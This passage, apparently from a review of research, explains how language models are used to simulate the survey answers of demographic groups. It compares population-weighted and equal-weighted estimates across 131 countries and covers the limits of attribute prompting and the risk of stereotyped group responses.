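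Replies to a few prompts can't establish a group's preferences in general. In PRISM, some models did much better on controversial subjects than in ordinary conversation, and others did much worse. A developer would need evidence from the kinds of requests the model will receive.

### Simulating groups that nobody has surveyed

Surveys don't exist for every question and population, so some researchers ask language models to fill the gaps. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate how a country would answer a question as follows:

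1. A language model selects the relevant attributes, always including age and gender.
2. The method lists every combination of these attributes and estimates its population share by multiplying the shares of the individual attributes.
3. A language model removes implausible combinations, invents a typical person for each of the others, and writes several perspectives that people in that cell might hold.
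4. A model predicts an answer for each perspective, and the method averages the predictions within each cell and then across cells.

The researchers compared the estimates with survey results from 131 countries. Giving every cell equal weight worked slightly better than weighting cells by population. The table shows the distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

| Model predicting the answers | Population weights | Equal weights |
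|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 |

This is surprising because population weights would give the right total if the weights and the prediction for every cell were correct. Wu and colleagues found that the predictions tended to be worse for cells with larger weights. Suppose 60% of people answer yes in a cell with 80% of the population, and 30% answer yes in a cell with the other 20%. The true total is 54%. If the model predicts 90% for the large cell and is right about the small one, population weights give 78%. Equal weights give 60%, which is closer only because they reduce the effect of the model's mistake.

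The population weights were also approximate, because multiplying the shares of separate attributes assumes that the attributes are unrelated. In the 100-person example, 52% are young and 48% are northern, so the method would estimate that 25% are young northerners, but the true figure is 12%. Wu and colleagues warn that equal weighting is not a general rule of fairness, and their result does not justify giving a cell of ten people the same influence as a cell of ten million.

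The simulated cells were also compared with real survey respondents, who were available for 79% of the cells. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average error was 0.27 for cells and 0.21 for whole countries. When the method used only one perspective per cell, the cell error rose to 0.38. Even people who share several attributes disagree enough that a single typical person represents them badly.

Naming a group in the prompt is less reliable. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, asked models to predict how groups had answered three large surveys. For the strongest model in each of five families, naming the group raised the average match from 80.1 to 81.1 out of 100 when the model stated the answer percentages directly. Correcting the predictions with real survey answers raised it to 86.2. One to ten real examples could be enough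 for a useful correction, but the correction worsened the match for some groups.

Giving a model more detail about a person can make its predictions worse. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested five small open models on five rating tasks with every combination of the recorded attributes. When prompts about attributes helped at all, the best ones usually named between one and three, and naming every attribute reduced agreement with human raters. On politeness, mentioning race alone lowered Llama's agreement score from 0.35 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The attributes that best predicted human ratings did not reliably help the models. Yang found that reward models, too, usually matched a group's opinions better without a prompt describing the group.

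A model may also respond strongly to a group's name for the wrong reason. Wu and Bodhwani warn that it can exaggerate differences that real respondents don't show. Averaging several simulated people doesn't correct this if they all repeat the same stereotype. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the plausibility check in their method can remove combinations that really exist. If it removed young northerners from the 100-person example, those 12 people would have no influence on the estimate under either set of weights.
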